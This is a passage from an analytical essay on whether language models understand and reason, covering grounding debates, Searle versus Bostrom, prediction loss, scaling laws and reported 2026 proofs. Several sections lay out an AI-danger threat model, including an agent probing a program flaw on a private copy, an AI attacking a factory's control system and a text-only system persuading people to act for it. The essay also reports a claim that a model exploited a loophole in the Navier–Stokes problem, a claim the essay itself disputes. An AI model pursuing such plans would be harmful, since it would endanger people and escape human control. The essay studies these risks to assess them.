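Other philosophers and scientists dispute the definition itself. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews the debate. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, a view called conceptual-role semantics. This view works well for a word like "electron", because nobody has seen one and most people know only that electrons are negatively charged, belong to atoms and carry current. It has difficulty with Hinton's two families, since nothing in their matching family trees shows which family is English.

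Anders Søgaard thinks that even reference, the link between a word and its object, is probably learnable from raw text, because the deeper statistics of word use are stable across languages. William Merrill and colleagues studied a formal version of the question, in which a learner sees only text, but the text includes assertions, such as a statement that two expressions have the same value. If every expression keeps its value wherever it appears, the learner can imitate understanding of the language. If the value may change with context, as it does for "here", "she" and many other ordinary English words, the task can become impossible for any computer. Even where no method always succeeds, a learner may still get close in practice, and the record so far suggests fairly close.

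Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that a language model can meet the conditions for reference without having a body. Human feedback is one possible route: if a rater marks down an answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the mark depends on where the tower actually is, and training adjusts the weights accordingly. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that feedback matters this much, because he thinks it mainly controls a model's outputs and leaves its internal representations largely unchanged. He notes that earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities before they received such training. His view is plausible for training in politeness but less obviously true of the long reinforcement learning on mathematics and code that developers now use.

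Many current models take images as well as text, but this connects their words to the world less reliably than one might expect. Xie and Alanwar tested robots whose controllers received camera images and a written instruction. In a scene where only the instruction identified the task, one controller carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials. In scenes where the layout of the objects was enough to identify the task, they swapped the instruction, and the controller carried out the new one in 0% of trials. It had learned to ignore the instruction when the layout was enough. Vision-language models often have the opposite fault and answer questions about a picture without using the picture. So a model that takes both images and text may still not connect them, because training rewards any shortcut that produces the right output.

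Tools are another route, because an agent can observe the effects of its actions and adapt to them, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. When a model runs a program and receives an error message, the message is text, but its wording depends on what the computer just did. The octopus had no equivalent, since it couldn't observe a coconut.

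Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) make the sceptical case in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. A person answers a question by interpreting reliable material, and can also check the world directly. A language model turns the question into tokens and produces more tokens, which a person then interprets. The paper argues that the model therefore gets round the grounding problem, without solving it, by using material that people have already grounded. The authors count an answer as sound only if an ideally informed person could have drawn everything in it from reliable sources, and call anything beyond that a hallucination. They think hallucinations are part of the design and will not disappear like an ordinary bug.

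The first half of this seems right for a pure text predictor but less so for an agent. A model has no direct access to the world, but a physicist has no direct access to electrons either and relies on instruments. Floridi and colleagues themselves recommend tools and verification to make the models more reliable. Their claim about hallucination is the one that matters for danger, because it predicts that models will make mistakes.

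Xie and Alanwar take a position in between. They compare a language to a shared codebook in which each word is an index. A model can learn the indices and the relations between them from text, but the senses supply the content. That content varies between people. One study they cite found between 5 and 13 different meanings of words such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that everyone else meant the same thing. People can still talk about penguins, so using a word competently can't require everyone to attach exactly the same content to it.

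### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Searle reviewed it that October in The New York Review of Books and used the Chinese room against it. He argued that fearing a malicious superintelligence makes sense only if its malice is real, and that real motives require consciousness. In his view, running a program does not produce consciousness, so a computer has no motives, and the prospect of computers rising up by themselves to kill us is "not a real danger". He accepted that somebody could program robots to kill people, and that it need not matter whether a computer is conscious if it can fly planes and win at chess. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sided with him.

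Bostrom's argument does not depend on malice, though. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves consciousness open. In a footnote, Bostrom says it is irrelevant to his concerns whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that the worry is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of an objective that may not match what people value.

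Olle Häggström's *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?* accepts the Chinese room for the sake of argument and argues that a robot uprising would still be possible. Searle had conceded that a computer might in principle duplicate all of a human brain's outward behaviour. Häggström calls whatever plays the part of a desire in such a machine a "z-desire". A person can form a desire to wipe out humanity, so the duplicate can form a z-desire to do it, and the victims would not notice the difference. Similarly, a chess program that tunes its own scoring of positions by playing against itself might come to favour putting both rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to. Its opponent would have to deal with the rooks whether or not the program really chose to put them there.

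Searle also wrote that an artificial brain's behaviour is irrelevant if its inner processes are wrong. That is a reasonable rule for explaining the mind, but a bad one for somebody crossing the road in front of a self-driving car, whose safety depends on what the car does. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard makes roughly this complaint in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (2014).

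Searle could make a better case by arguing that some human abilities may depend on consciousness, so that a machine without it could never plan or model other minds as well as people do. MIRI concedes that nobody can rule this out. But it is a prediction about competence, which tests can check, and Searle can't combine it with his thought experiment, in which the room gives perfect answers. Consciousness would also matter because a conscious machine's welfare would count morally.

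### What the danger requires

To be dangerous in the way Bostrom describes, a system has to predict the consequences of possible actions, choose actions that serve some goal, and have the means to carry them out. Here, a system has a goal if its choices consistently push towards some outcome. A later section covers how far present models have goals, and which ones.

| | Predicts consequences | Chooses to serve a goal | Has means to act |
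|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes, on the board | Yes, winning | Only by moving pieces |
| Pure text predictor | In part, as text about what happens next | Not beyond continuing the text | Only through people who read its output |
| Agent with tools | In part, and it can check by trying | Yes, at least the task it has been given | Commands, web requests, messages |

A chess program is superhuman on the first two counts but harmless, because it can only play chess. The entry for readers in the second row is less reassuring than it looks, because a text-only system could persuade people to act for it. Häggström made this point in his 2023 talk *AI risk as a global environmental problem*, in reply to the objection that such a system can't affect the physical world. The table leaves out consciousness, and it includes Harnad's grounding only so far as a system needs it to predict well.

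### A flaw in a program

Finding and exploiting a software flaw is an example. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a name of up to 100 characters but never checks the length. If someone sends 300 characters, the extra 200 overwrite whatever is stored next to the name. Usually the program crashes, but if the overwritten data determines what the program does next, the sender can take control of it with a carefully chosen "name". Textbooks have described this kind of flaw for decades.

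An agent looking for such a flaw reads the code and predicts, from the many similar programs in its training data, that the missing check may matter. It sends an overlong name to its own copy of the program. The copy crashes, and the error report shows where. The agent changes the input and tries again, perhaps hundreds of times, until the input has the intended effect.

The three objections have little force here. The program fails in the same way whether or not the agent understands any more than Searle does in his room. The flaw depends only on the name's length, so it does not matter if, as Harnad could say, the agent has never connected the word "name" to a person who has one. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on code cannot learn what running the code does, but this agent can run it.

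Software is the most favourable case for the agent, because it can learn everything it needs to know about a program by reading text or trying things. But suppose the program controls the valves in a factory. The code mentions "valve 14" but may not record that the valve sticks in cold weather, or that the night shift always opens it by hand. A plan that depends on the valve needs these unwritten facts. The agent can't rehearse on a private copy of the factory, and a failed attempt may alert the staff, so a gap in its knowledge of the factory could easily ruin the plan.

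### When a lack of understanding would matter

If a lack of understanding causes predictable failures, it weakens steps 2 and 3. Failures in unfamiliar conditions, like the taxi network's, would count against the general reasoning in step 2. A permanent tendency to invent things would hold back the growth in step 3, especially in long tasks. An agent with an independent 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step would complete a 100-step plan only about 37% of the time. If it could check its work and catch nine in ten of those mistakes, it would succeed about 90% of the time. So hallucination could be built into the design, as Floridi and colleagues think, and still do little to stop a machine that can test its results. It would be a much greater obstacle where the machine can't test its results or has only one chance.

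If a model's lack of understanding doesn't affect its behaviour, it weakens none of the six steps. Searle would object to calling what the model has "knowledge" in step 1, but the later steps rely only on the information in the model and its effect on predictions, whatever we call that information.

Misunderstanding can also make a competent machine more dangerous. In 2012, faulty trading software at the American firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million, as MIRI recounts. The software had no malice and did not understand money, but it was fast, had access to the market, and did something its programmers had not intended. Anyone certain that language models understand nothing therefore has good reason to be careful about what those models are connected to.

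## From predicting text to reasoning beyond it

A model could learn everything people have written and still reason no better than they do. Step 2 is the claim that training takes it beyond human reasoning, first through predicting text and then through practice on problems. Many people find the part about prediction absurd, because they expect a machine that learns to continue human writing to become, at best, a good imitation of a human writer. Whether prediction has that limit depends on what the training rewards.

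### What prediction pays for

Cross-entropy loss is the average, over a text, of the error that pretraining reduces: the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the real next token. In base-2 logarithms, a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, 1/4 costs two bits, and complete confidence in the right token costs nothing. If p(x) is how often token x really comes next and q(x) is the model's probability for it, the average cost is

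loss = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

The loss is lowest when q matches p exactly. Even then it is rarely zero, because a perfect predictor still has a loss of one bit on each fair coin toss recorded in the text.

Suppose a text contains "47 × 83 = 3901", and treat the answer as a single guess. A model that can't multiply and guesses evenly among the 9,000 four-digit numbers has a loss of log₂ 9,000, or about 13 bits. A model that can multiply and gives 3901 a probability of 99% has a loss of about 0.01 bits. A model with partial skill might know that the answer ends in 1, because 7 × 3 is 21, and that it is probably near 50 × 80. If it guesses evenly among the 80 numbers between 3,600 and 4,400 that end in 1, its loss is 6.3 bits.

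The formula has no term for how clever the author was. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, drew the general conclusion in interviews in 2023. When the detective in a novel gathers everyone on the last page and begins to name the murderer, a model has to have followed the clues to predict the name well. Sutskever also told Dwarkesh Patel that a model might go beyond every author it had read by working out how a person of exceptional insight would answer, even if no such person exists. That idea is weaker, because an imaginary person has left no writings, so pretraining never corrects a wrong guess about what that person would say.

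Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* gives a neater example. The internet probably contains a list in which each line has the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever made the list only had to pick 89 and 97 and multiply them. A model predicting the line sees 8633 first and has to factor it, which is harder, and the difference in difficulty grows quickly as the numbers get larger. Much other text is also harder to predict than to write. A reporter only has to write down who won an election, while a model predicting the report has to forecast the winner.

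Predicting a text can require more intelligence than its writer had. But nobody knows a practical way to factor products hundreds of digits long on an ordinary computer, and no model has learned to do it, even though that would help it predict some of its training text.

Prediction also rewards matching what people write, including their mistakes. If 5% of the people who write out a certain sum get it wrong, the best predictor gives 5% of its probability to wrong answers. To do this, it has to work out both the correct answer and how often people miss it. A pretrained model may therefore be more capable than it appears when it continues an ordinary person's text.

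### When training misses the reward

The argument so far shows that being able to multiply would help a model predict text, but not that training will produce the ability. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. With ordinary training on questions and answers, fewer than 1% of the results were right, and a network with twelve layers did no better than one with two. The networks quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third from the right, but never the four in the middle. Each of those four depends on many products and their carries (the fourth digit from the right depends on ten products), and guessing all four at random would succeed about once in 10,000 tries.

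The same two-layer design then reached 100% when Bai and colleagues trained it differently. Their training examples at first included the written-out steps of the calculation, and they removed a few steps at a time until only the question and the answer remained. The network had been large enough from the start, but ordinary training had settled into a state where every small adjustment made the results worse, even though a much better state existed.

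Researchers disagree about the cause of this difficulty. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes it to how the calculation is laid out, since each step of long multiplication on paper involves only two digits and a carry. On either account, a model's ability depends on the details of its training as well as on what the loss would reward in principle. The prediction argument removes a limit that many critics had assumed, but it doesn't show how capable a particular model will become.

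It also answers the claim that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that this claim confuses levels, because at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a next-sensation predictor. "Next-token predictor" describes the training objective, and finding out what the network does as a result requires looking inside it or testing it.

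### Do errors pile up?

LeCun's best-known argument against these models is that their errors compound as answers get longer. A model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each step has a probability e of leaving the set of good answers, and the model never recovers. Then an answer of n steps is good with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At 1% per step, this gives the 37% chance mentioned earlier of finishing a 100-step plan, and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of finishing a 1,000-step plan.

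The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that errors are never corrected. A model that catches and repairs nine errors in ten cuts a 1% error rate to 0.1%, so it can write 1,000 steps with the same 37% chance of success. If another check independently catches and repairs nine in ten of the remaining errors, the model can write 10,000 steps with the same chance. Each such check allows an answer ten times longer, so the number of checks can grow much more slowly than the length of the answer.

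This argument depends on the checks being independent. A model that misread the question will probably misread it again when it reviews its work, so the review may catch almost nothing. Running a program or comparing a result with a measurement provides a check that doesn't share the model's misunderstanding. An outside check also lets a developer discard failed attempts. If each attempt has a 37% chance of being sound, ten independent attempts have a 99% chance of including at least one sound answer, but this is useful only if something can identify it. LeCun's objection therefore remains fairly strong for long answers that nobody can test, but is much weaker elsewhere.

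### What the hallucination theorems prove

There is also a mathematical proof that language models cannot avoid some false statements, which seems to support the view of Floridi and colleagues that hallucination is part of the design. The proof, in *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024) by Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, uses an old technique from the theory of computation. It lists all possible language models and pairs each with a question. It then defines the true answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's reply, the true answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's reply, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question.

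The proof is sound, but it applies to any computer program that answers questions, and to humans too if the brain does nothing that a computer could not. Its "truth" is a function constructed to make the models fail. The theorem doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong about the questions people ask.

Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a pretrained model whose probabilities match its data will get some arbitrary facts wrong. If the model hasn't learned an obscure person's birthday, for example, it can't work out the date by reasoning. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in a body of text is a good estimate of the share that don't appear at all. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

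But the theorem covers models that always answer, and a finished system could say that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests for how often models guess. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a mistake or a blank, so guessing a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, while admitting ignorance scores zero. If tests deducted nine points for a mistake, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure. Neither set of theorems has much bearing on reasoning, since the product of two numbers can be worked out without looking it up, as a birthday must be.

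### Language and thought in the brain

Critics of language models also draw on neuroscience to argue that mastering language does not teach a machine to reason. *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather Than Thought* (2024), by Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson, reviews the evidence. The brain areas that respond to sentences are mostly inactive while people do sums or solve logic problems. Some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can still do arithmetic, play chess and reason about causes.

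The brain scans show that people can think without language, but they are not evidence for the claim the critics need, that nothing can learn to think from language. A network trained on written proofs is fitted to the output of whole brains, including the areas that did the mathematics, and not just the language areas. The objection has more weight for kinds of thinking that people seldom write out, such as judging by eye whether a shelf will hold.

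Some researchers prefer to build the separation into the system. Niimi (2026), in *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, trained a small model on which smartphone brands, prices and ratings go together in Amazon reviews, and connected it to GPT-2, which wrote the text. Together they predicted real reviews better than GPT-2 alone, with a loss of 3.32 against 3.59. Niimi chose GPT-2, an old model, because leading models may already have formed world models. The experiment shows that the separation helps a weak model, but not whether a strong one needs it. Niimi also rightly points out that next-token prediction gives no direct incentive to model causes, and the network that predicted orbits without learning gravity is a good example. The incentive is indirect, and exists only where knowing the cause improves the prediction.

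### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, using puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023. The reasoning models beat ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size both failed completely, and near that size the reasoning models began to write less reasoning. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

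Within days, the researcher Alex Lawsen published a reply in which he found that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three, yet the Apple team had marked the models as failing them. Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves ran into limits on answer length, and reported that models did well when he asked for a short program that prints the moves.

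Lawsen's point about the impossible puzzles is decisive, but his point about length is less convincing for ten discs, because 1,023 moves take roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the models' limits. LeCun's argument that errors compound explains those failures better. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will complete the whole list only 36% of the time, and a person writing out the moves would make mistakes too. Apple showed that the models of 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long, dull procedure by writing out every step. Lawsen's test suggests that they knew the procedure, and a model with tools can have a computer carry it out.

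### Practice with an answer key

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems changes what a model learns from. Suppose a pretrained model solves a certain competition problem once in fifty tries. The developer has it write 200 solutions, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. About four match. Training then makes those four solutions more probable and the others slightly less so. In the simplest version the change to the weights is proportional to

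(reward − average reward) × the direction that makes this attempt more probable

With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward here is 0.02. Training subtracts this average from each reward, so it makes each correct answer more likely with a weight of +0.98 and each wrong answer less likely with a weight of −0.02. Next time, the model may solve the problem once in twenty tries. The developer repeats the process over a very large number of problems.

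Unlike pretraining, which teaches a model to predict what a human wrote next, this procedure reinforces whatever worked. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated this by training a pretrained model with reinforcement alone, using no human-written worked solutions. The model's score on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Its solutions grew much longer as training went on, and it began to recheck earlier steps, which DeepSeek had not taught it to do.

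Pretraining on text still matters, because the formula gives no push if every attempt fails, so a model must already be good enough to succeed occasionally by luck. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found that when models with only pretraining attempted each problem many times, they eventually solved as many problems as the versions with reinforcement learning, or more. Reinforcement learning may therefore only make a model more dependable at what it could already do. But dependability matters a great deal in long problems. A model that finds the right step one time in ten will get through ten steps in a row once in ten billion tries, while one that finds it nine times in ten will succeed 35% of the time.

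Software is the other large supply of checkable problems, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Genewein and colleagues mention that an AI system moved Bun, a tool of some 500,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also think that data models generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world, may make up for a shortage of good human text. The leading models of 2026 have all had long training of this kind, so even a correct argument about pure text predictors no longer applies to them.

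### Mathematics in 2026

A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. That makes mathematics the best place to test whether a system first trained on text can go beyond it.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for showing whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed under these equations grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest, is pushed by a smooth outside force, and develops a shrinking, stretching vortex that blows up. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The agents produced around 130 billion tokens of output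 on the problem.

Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that most specialists care about a fluid with no outside force. The institute's official wording allows one, so the prize problem is settled, but three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method can't extend to the unforced case. Howlett says the model exploited a loophole. This overstates the model's role, since OpenAI says that its own staff gave the forced versions of the question to some groups of agents. The staff also moved agents from other problems when this one looked promising, and passed useful ideas between groups.

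On November 20, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a 79-page paper, written with extensive help from AI, on blow-up without any outside force. A day later, they had still not released the numerical calculation their argument depends on, Faisal (2026) noted in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*.

The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that every zero has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even whole numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints the joint statement by the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics.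 According to the statement, dozens of people had compiled the proof within a day. Separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several independent programs accepted the proof.

This is evidence against the idea that errors must accumulate. A system that left an average of one uncorrected error per million lines would have about a 1 in 24 million chance of producing 17 million correct lines. The result also came earlier than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

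How much of this is new thinking is harder to judge. In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that this earlier proof used many ideas "that people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. The Riemann proof looked different to him at first glance. No human yet fully understands it, according to James Maynard, another Oxford mathematician, in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose the approach, and Claude then went beyond what he knew in parts of the mathematics. Even if the proof only combined known ideas, doing so in a way that nobody had managed in 167 years would count as reasoning beyond the text.

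A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, gives a success rate that announcements like these don't, because nobody announces the failures. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, consists of very hard problems with definite answers. When it came out in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of the problems, and scores have risen sharply since. Some of the rise came from an Epoch AI audit that corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

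Scores on unsolved problems were still very low. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) picked 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026, choosing those that seemed hardest and most interesting. Each model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, without help, within limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two of them (3%), and the other four models settled none. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a model may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. The systems behind the famous proofs were also stronger and had far more computation. Even so, the low scores help correct the impression that models in general public use can now solve any problem in mathematics.

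### Fifty problems in physics

Work in theoretical physics is somewhat harder to check, since a formal checker can't verify a physical argument, but many calculations end in a number that can be checked. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 research calculations with unpublished answers from specialists in areas ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical one. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. Several of its answers first looked wrong, but in each case the specialists found mistakes in their own solutions. On average, each problem cost about $2.30 and took about 18,000 tokens, roughly a seven-millionth of the number used for Navier–Stokes.

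One of the problems shows what separated stronger models from weaker ones. It required adapting a published calculation for a five-dimensional black hole to four dimensions, which took one of the original physicists about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 found the paper but copied its five-dimensional formulas unchanged. GPT-6 Astra adapted them to four dimensions.

No other model solved the one problem Astra missed, which required working backwards from a curve to the equation that produces it. Astra still solved 46 problems without internet access, from which Chandra and colleagues infer that it has memorised much of the physics literature. They ran each test only once, so small differences between scores mean little. The problems all extend known techniques, and none requires a new theory.

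A correct number can also come from a bad argument. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, therefore tests derivations. It includes 43 problems in which some theoretical condition differs from the published source. The models' remaining failures include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes.

### Where nobody can mark the answer

The mathematical results refute the strong form of the imitation objection. A system whose training started with human text has proved true statements that no human had proved, and a computer has verified each step. Guessing blindly and using the computer to reject bad guesses can't explain these results. A 100-step proof with ten plausible options at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible forms, so the model has to be proposing good steps most of the time.

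Step 2, however, is a claim about general reasoning, and training by reward requires a way to score the model's answers. A computer can test a program in seconds, but a drug trial takes years, and a government tries a foreign policy once without learning what the alternative would have done. Developers can use human raters or other models as judges in such cases, but training then strengthens whatever the judge approves of, including mistakes the judge misses.

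Alternatively, skill acquired on checkable problems may carry over to other problems. There is some reason to expect this, since breaking a problem into parts and looking for one's own mistakes are useful in most work. The physics results are modest evidence for it, though they too come from problems with definite answers. But Chandra and colleagues find that current agents are poor at choosing worthwhile problems, dwell on details that a physicist would find dull, and seldom switch to a better question when the original proves too hard. They say that they can't quantify any of this and that other researchers may have had different experiences. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

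The argument about danger may not depend much on whether a model can plan a wedding. Breaking into a computer system is highly checkable, because the attempt works or it doesn't, and much of AI research consists of experiments that a computer can score. Persuading a particular official is only partly checkable, and running a country is hardly checkable at all. If a model's reasoning skill never spread beyond problems with clear answers, it could still become superhuman at hacking and AI research while remaining mediocre at persuading officials and running countries.

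## Whether capability keeps growing with current architectures

Step 3 is the claim that more computation and better methods will keep making AI more capable until it matches people across most cognitive work. The systems behind the famous proofs of 2026 used far more computation than an ordinary user can buy. Computation has grown steadily for more than a decade, and researchers can measure it fairly well. They measure ability much less well, so most of the dispute is about how computation turns into ability.

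### The scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, its average error in predicting the next token. The results lay close to a smooth curve. If C is the computation used in training, then roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computation. These are poor returns, but the curve was so regular that a company could train some small models, extend the line, and estimate how well a very expensive model would predict text before paying for it.

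Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind improved the recipe in 2022. They described the loss with a formula in three parts:

loss = E + A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The other letters are constants that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated from experiments. The second term shrinks only with more weights and the third only with more data, so a developer who enlarges the network without finding more text soon gains very little. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on most tests than Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many weights and about a fifth as much training text, although training each model took about the same amount of computation.

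These laws summarise past experiments, and nothing guarantees that the pattern will continue. Genewein and colleagues find that the laws have predicted progress well over a limited range, but simple versions sometimes break down.

### From computation to ability

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computation, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on hardware, and better algorithms do the same job with about a third of the computation. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 by 3 gives 11.25, which they round down to ten. Researchers estimate the algorithmic factor by tracking how much computation it takes to match a fixed result, such as the accuracy of a well-known image-recognition network from 2012. More recent estimates of this factor are about six, which would double the total.

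On Kaplan's curve, a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the loss by only 11%. A small drop in loss can still come with a large gain in one ability, because the loss is an average over every token and some abilities affect very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a multiplication and the model's loss is 2 bits per token. If the model went from being unable to multiply to multiplying almost perfectly, it would save about 13 bits on each answer, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0013 bits, or less than a tenth of one percent.

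Steady improvement can also look like a sudden jump. If a problem takes 20 steps and a single mistake ruins the answer, a model that gets 80% of steps right solves the problem about 1% of the time. The success rate rises to about 12% when the model gets 90% of steps right, 36% at 95%, and 82% at 99%. A test that counts only final answers would show almost no progress for a long time and then a large gain. For this reason, some researchers think that the "emergent" abilities of large models come partly from how tests are scored.

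Extra computation can also go into searching for an answer, but this may help little. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead by brute force takes about 35 times as much computation. Chess programs became strong because programmers, and later training, taught them which moves to ignore. Genewein and colleagues think the same is true of search in general, so more computation improves ability mainly when people or training processes produce a better way to use it.

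Growth in effective compute would matter even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed task falls at least fourfold a year, even without growth in spending. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So even someone who rejects step 3 completely should expect the strongest results of 2026, including those in hacking, to become cheap.

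### Running out of text

Scaling a model by Hoffmann's formula requires more data as well as more weights, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade.

Models can write unlimited text, but training a model on its own output tends to make it worse. Each model produces unusual words and facts slightly too rarely, so the next model learns from a sample with even fewer of them, and after several rounds they disappear. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024.

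The decline depends on training with unfiltered output. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go entirely by playing itself and became far better than any human. In each round, it used search to find better moves than its network would have picked alone, then trained the network to pick those moves without search. The rules of the game determined the winner, so each round added reliable information that the network did not already have. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works similarly, and Genewein and colleagues report that this kind of later training has begun to use at least as much computation as pretraining.

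A shortage of text need not hold back progress in mathematics, programming or other subjects with a good simulator or a reliable checker. It is still a serious limit in subjects without one, such as diplomacy, because nobody can generate many realistic peace negotiations and know which would have ended the war.

### Money, power and chips

Spending growth is the least secure of the three factors. At 2.5 times a year, a company that spends $10 billion now would be spending nearly $1 trillion in five years. If spending merely stayed level, the other two factors would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, and a tenfold gain would take about eighteen months instead of one year. The slowdown would probably be worse than that, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which level spending would limit.

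Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, add that running the models now uses more energy than training them, because so many people use them and run-time reasoning multiplies the computation each question needs. They point to local power grid failures and heavy water use. Genewein and colleagues warn that a very large cluster may also spend much of its time moving data between chips instead of computing.

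Higher revenue and greater efficiency can offset these costs, though nobody knows for how long. Belova and colleagues propose replacing the single giant model with many small ones, each trained on carefully structured knowledge of one field. Another small model would split up each question and send the parts to the relevant models. The researchers expect this system to be superhuman in each field and eventually to approach the breadth of AGI, using a fraction of the energy. If they are right, scaling up one giant model is wasteful, but the argument for danger gets stronger, because a system that runs on ordinary devices is much harder to control than one that needs its own power station.

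### Uneven abilities

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the problem is what the models learn. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she describes a test in which Apple researchers added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average." The answer is 190, but a model that uses every number will subtract the five small kiwis and get 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with such details.

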